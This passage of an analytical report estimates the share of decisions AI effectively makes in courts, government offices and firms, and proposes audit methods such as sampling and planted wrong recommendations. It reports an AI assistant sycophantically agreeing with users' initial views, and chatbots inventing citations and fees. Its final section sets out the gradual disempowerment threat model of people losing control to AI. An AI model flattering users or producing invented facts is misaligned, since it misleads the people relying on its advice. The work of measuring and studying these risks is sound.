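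On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the injunction and gave the case to another judge. Law360's *'Grave Errors': 5th Circ. Boots Judge After AI 'Botch Job'* reports that the court blamed careless use of AI and "extraordinarily grave errors". *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) reports that the opinion also said the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent," had ignored and manipulated the law.

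That remark reads as a rebuke, not a finding that AI decided the case. The appeals judges also disagreed with Wingate about the law, and spent ten pages telling the next judge how to read it. And the injunction they vacated was not the order that Wingate had said his clerk drafted with Perplexity. It would therefore be a mistake to count the injunction as a decision made by AI, despite the publicity.

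### Why errors reveal so few cases

The Mississippi errors nearly stayed hidden. Wingate removed the original order from public view, and the appeals judges called themselves "lucky" that the state had filed a copy as an exhibit. Wingate explained AI's role only after a senator asked him to, three months later. Arrington reports that the appeals judges found another invented case in the corrected order at oral argument, more than a year after Wingate issued that order.

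Courts catch AI-invented content from litigants more often than from judges. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) cites a database with an estimated 712 decisions worldwide about such content in court cases, about 90% of them from 2025. The difference may partly reflect incentives, because lawyers gain from exposing a rival's fake citation but may have to keep appearing before a judge they accuse.

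The number of exposed rulings also depends on how often AI makes mistakes that someone can check. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* found that GPT-5.1, a ChatGPT model from 2025, invented 6.57% of its legal citations. Take a draft ruling with ten citations from such a model:

- If each citation has the same independent chance of being invented, about half of drafts contain no invented case.
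- If chambers catch nine in ten of the invented citations, about 6% of rulings go out with at least one.
- If half of those rulings lead to a public admission that AI was used, about 3% of AI-drafted rulings come to light.

The two known rulings would then imply about 60 AI-drafted ones. If chambers instead caught 99% of the invented citations, the estimate would be about 600. Changing this one unmeasured rate multiplies the estimate by ten, so the number of known scandals is almost useless for estimating how many rulings AI drafts.

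As with Copilot's invented football match, errors reveal only the uses of AI that went wrong. If a clerk adopts a sensible answer with real citations, a party challenging the decision will find no sign of AI use. As AI models improve, people may follow them more often while making fewer embarrassing mistakes, so scandals could become rarer even as AI decides more cases.

### Judges who use AI openly

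A few judges disclose their use of AI. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a paper on AI and contracts, describes Ross, a case in which the majority and the dissent cited competing ChatGPT queries about whether the danger of a hot car is common knowledge. Since each side had a query to cite, ChatGPT probably did not settle the case.

Judges who speak openly about using AI can be criticised for it, and colleagues who see this may decide to say less. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit overturned a ruling in a Texas election case and noted that the district judge had told the *Wall Street Journal* about using AI on a case involving Texas election law. "Whether it was this case is uncertain," the court wrote, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026). Zeller argues in *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez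 Improperly Used AI* that the newspaper article didn't support any suggestion of misconduct, because the judge ran the AI only after writing the opinion. That judge, Xavier Rodriguez, co-wrote the survey of federal judges.

*Generative Gap Filling* compares a judge's private query to an expert report that neither side commissioned or can cross-examine. It proposes that judges tell the parties in advance which model, version, prompt and settings they intend to use. Researchers as well as litigants could then run the same prompt many times, or change its wording slightly, to see whether the answer reverses. A ruling that depended on an unstable answer would deserve a closer look, though the instability alone would not prove that the ruling depended on it.

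### Comparing the estimates

| Evidence | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, named tools | Judges who have ever used one at work | 62% |
| Survey, staff | Judges who say staff use AI for legal research | 40% |
| Detector | Complaints with AI text, early 2026 | 18% |
| Survey, "inform decisions" | Judges who use AI this way | 4.5% |
| Survey, "make decisions" | Judges who use AI this way | 1.8% |
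| Exposed errors | Judges who withdrew a ruling in 2025 and blamed staff use of AI | 0.1% |

None of these figures measures the share of rulings that AI effectively decided. The 62% is far too high, because a single search is enough to count. The 0.1% is almost certainly too low, because it includes only cases where there was a visible error, someone noticed it and a judge explained it. The 1.8% seems to come closest to measuring that share, but it leaves out clerks and counts only judges who would describe their own use so bluntly.

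The earlier calculation, which added direct decisions and research, put the share at about 0.7%. If 60% of chambers used AI research in half of their rulings, and it changed the outcome in one in ten of those, research alone would account for 3%. So a share between a fraction of 1% and a few percent seems plausible for late 2025. The largest uncertainty is how often different research would have changed the result, and a better survey of judges would not resolve it.

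### What carries over to companies

AI's share of decisions is probably higher in companies than in courts, so applying the judges' 1.8% to managers would be risky. Judges must explain their rulings to two sides who are looking for mistakes, and 38% of judges prohibit or discourage AI in chambers. Many companies encourage their staff to use AI, and a manager can often reject a supplier or a job applicant with a two-line message.

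The methods' blind spots carry over better to companies. Executives sign papers that analysts draft, just as judges sign what clerks draft, so a survey of executives alone will miss much of the AI use. When people say they use AI only for research, that research may be the main way AI influences their decisions. Exposed errors will be an even worse guide to AI use in companies than in courts. Mississippi's lawyers found the false claims in two days because they knew the case and wanted to win it. When a company memo contains an invented market figure, nobody may have both the knowledge to spot it and a reason to complain.

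## How could an organisation measure its own share?

An organisation can measure AI's share of its own decisions much better than outsiders can, because it holds the drafts and some of the chat logs and can ask staff what they did. No organisation seems to have published a full audit of its share, but an Australian government department, journalists in two American states and a European airport have tried parts of one.

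Suppose a benefits office takes 20,000 decisions a year and wants to know how many of them AI effectively made. It could proceed like this:

1. List the types of decision the office takes and give each a weight for importance before seeing any results.
2. Draw a random sample, with a separate draw for the most important decisions.
3. Reconstruct each sampled decision from drafts, version history and chat logs.
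4. Interview the officer who took it, with a written promise that their answers won't lead to punishment.
5. Have two people independently judge whether it meets both conditions for an effective AI decision.
6. Run two live tests. In one, auditors plant wrong AI recommendations and count how many the officers catch. In the other, a second officer decides the same cases without AI.

### Which decisions, and how many?

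The list should cover every decision staff make, including those for which nobody is supposed to use AI. The US Department of Veterans Affairs compared its chatbots to search engines, but its inspector general found that they were drafting clinical notes, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026).

An organisation also needs to record refusals and approvals separately. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes hiring managers who consider a successful candidate's whole file but reject low scorers with a click. A benefits office could easily treat an AI assistant's advice the same way, reviewing the whole file before approving a claim but refusing one with a click.

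The number of decisions to sample depends on the margin of error *e* and the expected share *p*:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. The required sample is largest when *p* = 0.5, and for a margin of 5 points this gives 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 385 decisions. An office with two million decisions would need hardly any more. If the true share is only 5%, the same sample gives a margin of about 2 points, but a 1-point margin would take more than 1,800 decisions.

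A plain random sample works badly for rare, important decisions. Suppose 200 of the 20,000 decisions are major, such as stopping a disabled person's entire income, and the office gives each of these a weight of 100 and every other decision a weight of 1. The major decisions then carry about half the total weight, but a random sample of 385 would contain only about four of them. If AI had effectively made one of those four, AI's true share of all major decisions could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 81%.

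The office should instead sample, say, 285 routine decisions and 100 major ones. If AI effectively made 14 of the routine ones (4.9%) and 20 of the major ones (20%), its estimated share of all 20,000 decisions is 5.1% by count and 12.5% by weight, with a margin of about 3 points on the weighted figure. The raw total of 34 out of 385 (8.8%) is not a valid estimate of either share, because the auditors deliberately sampled major decisions at a higher rate.

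### Reconstructing a decision

The closest precedent for this step comes from Victoria, Australia, where a child protection worker used ChatGPT to draft a court report about a young child whose parents faced charges for sexual offences. The report mentioned a doll that the father had used for sexual purposes, then credited the parents with providing "age-appropriate toys". The worker's manager signed it, and a department lawyer spotted the problem about a week later. The *DFFH ChatGPT investigation report* (2024), by the state's information commissioner (OVIC), found that the court report did not change what the department or the court decided.

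The department then had senior staff review all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year. They found signs of ChatGPT, such as American spelling or oddly glowing descriptions of parents, in 100 cases, or about one in eight. However, they often struggled to tell ChatGPT's writing from ordinary poor work, and sometimes disagreed. The department had picked this unit because it was already worried about it, so the result can't be used to estimate the share of documents that AI wrote across the department. It also doesn't measure how many decisions AI made.

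The department's logs showed that nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of its staff, had opened the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023, but the reviewers had no record of the prompts or replies.

With full chat logs, an organisation can work out who decided what. For KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* (2026), reporters used public records requests to obtain the chats of a city employee in Bellingham, Washington State. The employee had asked ChatGPT to write requirements for a software contract that would "favor" one supplier, VertexOne, over a rival. At least 16 of the 350 final requirements matched ChatGPT's text word for word. VertexOne won the $2.7 million contract with a bid about $1 million higher than the rival's.

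But the order of events suggests that people made this choice. In late February 2025, the employee told a colleague that VertexOne was "by far everyone's strong preference", and the request for favourable wording came in March. ChatGPT probably helped carry out a decision staff had already made. The city has ordered an independent investigation. An auditor who only matched text would have missed the sequence, so the dates of drafts and prompts matter as much as their contents.

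In Kingsland, Georgia, ChatGPT seems to have supplied more of the substance. For Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), the reporter Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 records requests to over 120 local governments. Only Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell, handed over a complete history, of 1,974 sessions. In December 2025 Spell gave ChatGPT another county's proposed rules for data centres and asked it to rewrite them for Kingsland. The council passed the result 3–0 less than three months later.

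Spell had chosen to regulate data centres, and the other county's draft provided a starting point. But Downing (2026) reports in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* that the text referred to a zoning district the city apparently doesn't have. The city's water superintendent did not recognise one of ChatGPT's water fees and called another a mistake. The council later rescinded the ordinance. If nobody who knew the right fees checked them before the vote, the council would probably also have passed a different fee if ChatGPT had written one. Auditors may therefore need to split a decision like this, crediting Spell with the choice to regulate and ChatGPT with the fees.

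An organisation can also use timestamps to test what people say about their own checking. Spell told Hsieh that every ordinance gets human review. The AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) notes that some sessions lasted as little as three minutes before the text went on the council's agenda. Someone could still have read the text carefully after closing the chat, so short sessions justify more questions but don't prove that nobody reviewed it.

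Many logs will be missing. Bellingham's mayor said she had used ChatGPT without logging in, so it saved nothing (Sanford, 2025, *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*). US federal agencies may not have to keep their logs, because under new National Archives guidance, using AI does not automatically create a federal record (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). Auditors should therefore record a missing log as "unknown" and never as "no AI".

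### Interviewing and scoring

The Victorian department also tried asking employees. In April 2024 its chief information officer emailed the nearly 900 who had opened ChatGPT to request examples of "constructive and safe use", and ten replied.

The silence isn't surprising, because the email came after a scandal and an honest answer could amount to a confession. OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) warns that entering personal information into a public chatbot may breach the state's privacy principles. The benefits office would do better to use an outside interviewer who withholds names from managers. It would still have to correct any wrong decision that came to light, so it should promise to protect the officer but not to let the decision stand.

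The interviewer should ask what the officer had been inclined to do before seeing the assistant's answer. The two raters then score each case from the documents and the interview, without seeing each other's scores.

Simple agreement between raters can mislead when effective AI decisions are rare. If each rater says "yes" to 10% of cases at random, they will still agree 82% of the time, mostly by both saying "no". Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

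kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the raters agree on 90% of cases, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which is mediocre. Raters also need a "can't tell" option. If they mark 20 of the 100 major decisions as effectively made by AI and 15 as "can't tell", the office should report a range of 20% to 35%.

### Planting wrong recommendations

Reconstructing past decisions relies on memory and incomplete records. A live test can show directly whether officers notice when the assistant is wrong. Airports have run similar tests for over 25 years. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that new US baggage scanners would show screeners fictional weapons at random to keep them alert, and record how they responded.

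This technique, called **threat image projection**, adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button, and the system shows whether the item is fake. If it is, the system removes it from the image and the screener checks the bag again.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The fakes appeared in 2.9% of bags. Each screener had to see about 100 fakes for the scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. They advise a reliability of at least 0.8 if the scores have consequences for individuals.

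Screeners who were better at spotting fakes were also better at catching real items in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through the checkpoint. Overall, screeners caught the real items 79% of the time. They caught a higher share of the fakes, perhaps because some fakes look artificial. Their scores on the fakes also rose over the four years, but it is unclear whether they had become more skilled or had just seen the same images before.

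The benefits office could copy the design. Suppose its 30 officers ask an assistant on an office account for 6,000 recommendations a year. Auditors replace 3% of these, or 180, with wrong ones, and stop any resulting letter before it reaches a claimant. If officers catch 108 of the 180, the catch rate is 60%, with a margin of about 7 points. This rate is useful for the office as a whole but not for judging individuals, because each officer sees only six planted errors a year and would need about 17 years to see 100. For officers who use private accounts, auditors could instead slip a flawed AI-drafted memo into the papers awaiting signature.

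An officer who rejects everything would catch every planted error, so auditors also need to count how often officers reject good advice. A missed error also does not prove that AI made the decision, because the officer might have made the same mistake alone.

The UK regulator's *Human review* lists a similar test, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, as an option for checking that human review is meaningful. The regulator, the ICO, more firmly expects organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, and why. Keeping such a log takes much less work than planting errors. An organisation could use it to choose whom to interview, such as an officer who has overridden none of 500 recommendations.

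As the commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objected, planted errors catch only the failures that testers expect, and few would have expected the doll in the Victorian report. Tests with planted errors also miss people who spot a problem but don't act on it, perhaps because they fear liability. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates monitoring a system from having the power and resources to intervene. In the humanities grants case, the agency's acting chairman objected to some of ChatGPT's rationales, so he might have caught planted errors, but the DOGE staffers overruled him. Auditors should therefore record both whether the officer noticed the error and whether the wrong letter would have gone out.

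### Deciding the same case again without AI

In the second test, another officer gets the original application, without the first officer's notes, and decides it without AI. Two officers often disagree even when neither uses AI, so a different outcome doesn't necessarily mean that AI made the difference. The office therefore needs a third officer to decide the same cases without AI.

Suppose the assisted and unassisted decisions differ in 22% of cases, and the two unassisted decisions differ in 15%. If the officers are otherwise alike, the assistant must have changed at least 7% of decisions, because ordinary disagreement can explain only 15 of the 22 points. It could have changed as many as 37% if its changes and ordinary disagreement often cancelled out. With 200 cases, chance could account for the 7-point gap. With 1,000 cases, the gap's margin of error is about 3 points, but this would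 require 2,000 extra decisions, so most offices could run the test only for a few types of decision.

This test compares decisions made with and without the assistant, so it misses officers who would follow whatever answer they got. Planted errors reveal them better. The second officer may also take less care over a case that doesn't count, or consult a chatbot on a private phone.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making if they needed to, and the test also helps with this. If the second officers take three times as long or can't decide at all, the office depends on the assistant, whatever the share turns out to be.

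### Staff who know they are being watched

Chat logs contain more than work. The logs that Sanford obtained from Washington cities included cover letters for other jobs, a request for help declining a birthday party invitation, and questions about managing an employee with ADHD. The benefits office should therefore collect only the sessions about sampled cases. An outside party could search each officer's history for the case number and delete all other sessions, although officers could still withhold chats from private accounts.

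Labour law may also restrict the audit. In Germany, for example, an employer generally needs the works council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff. Staff consent is a weak substitute, because few people feel free to refuse their employer.

Officers may also change their behaviour once they know about the audit. They might check the assistant's advice more carefully for a month, or move their questions to their own phones. For the main sample, the office can avoid this by sampling decisions made before it announced the audit, if the logs still exist. Planted errors are harder to keep secret. The airport's screeners knew that the system monitored them, but not which bags contained fakes. If the office permanently plants errors and officers know this but not which cases contain them, they may stay more alert. That would be good for claimants, but the catch rate would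 no longer describe an office without tests.

### Can disclosure labels do the job?

Having staff label their AI use and counting the labels would be much cheaper. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Ethical principles* recommends that labels give the tool's version as well as its name, which would help an auditor rerun a prompt on the same model. It also recommends clear rules on when staff may use AI to create documents. But a label alone doesn't show how much the AI contributed.

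Staff also ignore such rules, as the unlabelled British and Swedish parliamentary texts suggest. In July 2024 the city of Everett, Washington, told its staff to label AI-generated material that it releases for public policy decisions. None of the records that Sanford reviewed from Everett and other cities carried a label, not even a letter to a congressman that ChatGPT wrote in full.

Statements by whole organisations can be just as misleading. Until February 2026, Australia's regulator of disability services stated that it did not use AI. According to APS AI Tracker's *NDIS Quality and Safeguards Commission*, it then disclosed that it used Microsoft's Copilot Chat and stated that AI makes no regulatory decisions. Staff could have started using AI long before the regulator updated its statement. And if an officer adopts Copilot's advice on a regulatory decision, the regulator could still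 say that a person made the decision.

Labels become more useful once an audit has shown how often staff apply them. If auditors find AI use in 100 routine files and only five carry a label, staff are labelling about one in 20. A later count of 50 labelled files would then suggest about 1,000 with AI use. But if a reminder email had doubled the rate of labelling, the count would be 100 and the same calculation would suggest 2,000, even though AI use had not changed.

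## How large is the share now, and which way is it moving?

Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of the AI decision share for managers or anyone else. Moon and Boudreaux wrote in April 2026 that there are no widely accepted metrics for tracking the erosion of human decision-making. *I started with a workplace question*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise treats an indicator of how often AI shapes consequential decisions as something researchers still have to develop.

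A rough calculation suggests that AI effectively makes between 0.5% and 24% of managers' decisions through informal use, and a few percent seems most likely. The share is probably rising, but the evidence for this is about how often people use AI, not how readily they follow its advice.

### A rough estimate for managers

The estimate multiplies two numbers:

AI decision share = fraction of decisions in which someone consults AI on the substance × pass-through

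"On the substance" leaves out managers who only wanted better wording. "Someone" includes an analyst who drafted the paper that the manager signed.

| Input | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers or firms that use AI for decisions | 15% | 60% | Surveys |
| Fraction of their decisions in which they consult it | 1/3 | 2/3 | Guess |
| All decisions in which someone consults AI | 5% | 40% | The two rows above, multiplied |
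| Pass-through | 0.1 | 0.6 | Experiments for the high figure, mostly a guess for the low one |
| AI decision share | 0.5% | 24% | The two rows above, multiplied |

The consulting firm Deloitte reports in *decision making with ai* that 60% of executives regularly use AI to support their decisions. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Enterprise Decision-Making Process* (2025) gives a lower figure from a survey of companies. Of the respondents, 93% said their company used AI, but only 15% named management decision support as an area of use. The 15% could be too low, because the paper presents the areas as slices of a pie chart, so companies may have named only their main use. In *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, Kemp of the polling company Gallup reports that 39% of American workers who use AI do so for general assistance or problem-solving, which is about 20% of all workers.

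The second row is a guess because these surveys count people or companies rather than decisions. Data on time spent using AI can't narrow the guess, because even 1.5 hours a week, the average Yotzov and colleagues found among executives, is enough time for dozens of short questions.

The experiments with radiologists and puzzle-solvers gave pass-through figures between 0.36 and 0.60, which supports the upper part of the range. But those researchers chose the advice at random, while a real assistant's advice depends partly on what the user seems to want. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), researchers recorded which way people leaned on 30 tasks, then let only some of them chat with an AI. On every task, the AI agreed with the user's initial leaning more than it disagreed. It still made people's choices less polarised on average, so it wasn't only repeating their views back to them.

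This matters because when an assistant repeats a manager's own opinion, the substance of the decision still comes from the manager. Suppose 40% of managers would switch if the assistant disagreed with them, but it disagrees in only a quarter of cases. It then changes their minds in 10% of consultations, which is one way to arrive at a figure of 0.1.

Another experiment suggests that the figure is unlikely to be much lower when people read the advice. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants answered correctly 45.7% of the time before reading an AI's analysis and 57.5% afterwards. So at least 11.8% of answers changed, and the real figure is higher because some participants also gave up correct answers. But managers may be harder to persuade, because they know their own staff and suppliers far better than participants know an invented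 case.

### Which input matters more?

The highest estimate is 48 times the lowest. Consultation accounts for slightly more of that range, since its high value is eight times its low one, compared with six times for pass-through. If researchers established that pass-through was 0.245, the geometric midpoint of its range, the share would still lie between 1.2% and 9.8%. If they instead established that people consult AI on 14% of decisions, the share would lie between 1.4% and 8.5%. Better data on one input would help, but the estimate would remain imprecise until both improved.

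The ends of the full range are unlikely, because both inputs would have to be extreme in the same direction. If each input is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, and the two errors are independent, the share has a 90% chance of being between 0.9% and 13%, with a median of 3.5%. These odds are no more reliable than the guesses used to set the ranges.

Multiplying averages also assumes that the managers who consult AI most are no more likely than others to follow it. Suppose half of managers consult it on 35% of their decisions and the other half on 5%, so the average is 20%. Suppose also that pass-through is 0.5 for one half and 0.1 for the other, an average of 0.3. Multiplying the averages gives 6%. But if the frequent users are also the ones who defer more, the true share is

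(0.35 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.1) / 2 = 9%

and if the frequent users defer less, it is

(0.35 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.5) / 2 = 3%

The first case seems more likely. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, people who trusted AI more consulted it more often and followed its wrong answers more often. People also have more reason to ask, and less reason to resist the answer, when they have no view of their own. But frequent users see more of an assistant's mistakes, and a manager may consult it mainly on difficult decisions that several colleagues will check anyway. An experiment that shows advice to every participant can't settle this, because it gives people who would never have asked the same weight as people who ask often.

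### What is rising, and what has levelled off?

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, from August 2026, is the newest repeated measure of workplace use. It reports that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. In the last quarter of 2025, Gallup found that 49% never used it, so about 51% did. The share of employees using AI has barely grown since then, but daily use has grown by a third.

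The Real-Time Population Survey, which economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming use to track generative AI, shows more growth in the number of users. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2% of employed adults used it for their jobs in May 2026, up from 40.7% six months earlier. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of work hours in which people use generative AI rose from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026.

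DeskTime, which sells time-tracking software, reports much faster growth. Its records of more than 50,000 users from 2023 to April 2026 show time spent in AI tools tripling every year. At that rate, time would have grown about sevenfold over the period in which the survey found growth of about 50%. DeskTime's customers are mostly office workers. Its total can grow because more of them start using AI or because each uses it for longer. Time spent in AI tools can also triple easily when it starts at only a few minutes.

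| Series | What it tracks | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, any use | How many employees have tried AI at work | About 51% to 53%, late 2025 to August 2026 |
| Gallup, daily use | How many have made it a habit | 12% to 16%, same period |
| Nordqvist, use for the job | How many workers use generative AI | 40.7% to 45.2%, November 2025 to May 2026 |
| The FRED Blog, hours assisted | How much working time involves it | 4.1% to 6.3%, third quarter of 2024 to second quarter of 2026 |
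| DeskTime, time in AI tools | Total time on tracked computers | Tripled each year, 2023 to April 2026 |

How often people use AI is more informative about the AI decision share than how many have tried it, because someone who opens a chatbot twice a year can't consult it on many decisions. The proportion of people using AI at least a few times a week rose by nearly a quarter between late 2025 and August 2026, from 26% to 32%. If consultation on decisions grew at the same rate and pass-through stayed constant, a share of 3.5% would have become 4.3%. This increase is far smaller than the uncertainty about the share's level, so researchers can be fairly confident that consultation is rising without knowing whether the share is 1% or 10%.

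No comparable series exists for pass-through. It could rise as models improve and people get used to trusting them, or fall as people learn where AI fails. Semafor reports that in the SAS survey of decision-makers, the most common reason for overriding an AI's decision was that it had not explained well enough how it reached its answer. Respondents cited this more than twice as often as the output being wrong. Models that write more convincing explanations might therefore be overridden less often, even if they were no more accurate.

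### Why a trend line can mislead

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI, and people have already misread the results in several ways. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, recalls a widely shared chart from September 2025 that seemed to show the start of a decline in use by large companies, with a dip from about 14% to 12%. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fitted two straight lines to the national series up to October 2025 and found that growth had instead sped up around August 2024, from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year. Poleg calls this turning point exploratory because software chose it for the best fit.

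In November 2025 the bureau changed its question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that this raised the measured share of businesses using AI from about 10% to 18%. Joining the two series would therefore make adoption appear to almost double in a few weeks, although businesses had changed very little. The new series does show real growth, from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

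In October 2026 the bureau changed the question again because an executive order had renamed AI "Super Intelligence". The next two readings were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name made little visible difference overall. In health care, use fell from 27.6% to 24.6% when the wording changed, but it had also fallen by three points in early February, when the wording stayed the same. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% of businesses were unsure whether they used it. That share had risen, but nobody has firmly linked the increase to the new name.

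Trends measured with AI-text detectors can mislead because the detectors may catch less when staff switch models. If the share of an agency's letters written by AI rises from 20% to 30% while the detector's sensitivity falls from 90% to 50%, the share of letters flagged drops from 18% to 15%, ignoring false alarms. Staff who learn to rewrite a chatbot's draft in their own style will also lower the share flagged without making more of the decisions themselves.

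Informal AI use can also become formal automation, which takes it out of the count. Gallup found that 49% of employees said their organisation had integrated AI by August 2026, up from 38% in late 2025. (Gallup added a "don't know" option in the third quarter of 2025, so earlier figures aren't comparable.) The shift happens where integrating AI means building it into the official procedure.

A hypothetical insurer settles 1,000 claims a month. At first, staff consult chatbots on their own initiative, and AI effectively makes 60 of the decisions. Two years later, the claims software recommends a payment for each claim. AI effectively makes 150 decisions through those recommendations and only 30 through chatbots. An AI agent settles another 100 claims that nobody signs. The share of claims that AI effectively decides through informal use has halved from 6% to 3%, but the share that AI effectively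 decides and a person signs has tripled to 18%. With the agent's claims, AI's total is 28%. A researcher who tracked only informal use would wrongly conclude that people were regaining control.

The share can keep rising after adoption stops growing if users consult AI on more of their decisions. If half of managers use AI and consult it on 10% of their decisions, with a pass-through of 0.3, the share is 1.5%. If they start consulting it on 40% of their decisions, the share rises to 6%, but a chart of how many managers use AI would not show the increase.

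### How far ahead can an S-curve see?

New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then level off near a ceiling. Forecasters often fit this pattern with a logistic curve:

y(t) = L / (1 + b × r^(−t))

where *y* is the share after *t* years, *L* is the ceiling, *r* controls how fast the share grows, and *b* sets the starting point. The difficulty is that curves with very different ceilings can look the same for years. The table compares a curve with a ceiling of 20% (*b* = 9, *r* = 2) and a curve with a ceiling of 80% (*b* = 39, *r* = 1.8).

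| Year | Ceiling of 20% | Ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 15.6% | 26.1% |
| 8 | 19.3% | 59.1% |

With an annual survey accurate to within a point or two, a forecaster could not use the first four readings to tell these curves apart. By year eight, AI effectively makes a fifth of decisions on one curve and most of them on the other. A logistic curve grows fastest at half its ceiling, so it is hard to estimate the ceiling from readings taken before growth slows.

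A slowdown can be misleading too. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a public data series hosted by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, starts with quarterly readings of 33.3%, 31.0% and 32.7% from the third quarter of 2024. The rate had risen to 45.2% by spring 2026, although a year earlier one could reasonably have concluded from those first three readings that workplace use had levelled off at about a third. The AI decision share is even harder to extrapolate because no one has measured it yet.

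### Questions that public data could settle

Forecasts are more useful when someone can later check them. Deloitte quotes a projection by the research firm Gartner that AI agents will augment or automate half of business decisions by 2027. Nobody will be able to tell whether that came true, because nobody counts business decisions, and an agent that summarises a report before a meeting might already have "augmented" one. These three questions would have clear answers:

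1. Will people use generative AI in at least 7.5% of American work hours in the second quarter of 2027, according to the series on FRED? The figure was 6.3% a year earlier. Growth at the average pace since 2024 would bring it to about 7.6%.
2. Will Pangram label at least 30% of the referee reports for the 2028 ICLR conference as fully AI-generated? The figure for 2026 was 21%. Forecasters should agree in advance on how to test the detector against the models that referees are using by then.
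3. By the end of 2028, will any government body or listed company publish an estimate of how many of its own decisions AI effectively made, based on a random sample of them?

The first question tracks how much people use AI, and the second tracks AI text in documents that feed into real decisions. Only the third is about the share itself, and a "yes" would be valuable mostly for the number that came with it. All three need a rule for what happens if the survey, the conference or the definition changes. The Census Bureau changed its wording twice in a year, so leaving out such a rule would invite disputes over the answer.

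### What the existing trackers leave out

The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society, along with related news. Its stated concern is gradual disempowerment, so its purpose is close to measuring the AI decision share. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* has a narrower aim and draws on adoption surveys, including those by Gallup and by Bick, Blandin and Deming.

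Such trackers depend on data that others publish, which mostly count users, firms and hours. These data don't show how many consequential decisions people make, how often they consult AI on the substance of those decisions, or how often different advice would have changed the result. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests supplementing adoption figures with interviews of people who use AI in a particular way or sector, which could fill some of these gaps.

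In RAND's interview, Boudreaux proposes tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether an AI handles one task or many. Employers could record all of these. A published series of override rates would be the first repeated evidence on anything like pass-through, though a falling rate could mean that staff had stopped checking or that the AI had improved.

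## What would a growing share mean for human control?

If AI effectively makes a few percent of managers' decisions and the share keeps growing, people may be slowly losing control of their institutions. Or they may just be getting better advice. Telling which is happening requires evidence beyond the growing share itself.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of society even if no AI ever tries to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

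1. Economies, governments and other large systems serve people's interests fairly well at present, though nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Some organisations already profit from things that are bad for people, and AI will help them do more of it.
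5. Problems in one system make the others worse. For example, a company can use its wealth to lobby for rules that make it richer still.
6. If enough systems drift away from what people want, people may become permanently unable to command resources or influence events, and might not even be able to secure food and shelter.

The second step includes the idea that people have influence partly because others need them. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future with today's rentier states, whose governments rely on oil or similar revenue instead of taxes. Rulers who need little from their citizens can more easily ignore them. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies might be in the same position.

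Losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state could reinforce each other. People who no longer earn wages have less money to spend on campaigns or on products they like. If AI models produce most news and entertainment, they may also shape what people think about handing over more decisions. Politicians might still "ostensibly make the decisions" while AI advises them on which laws to pass, drafts the text and interprets existing law.

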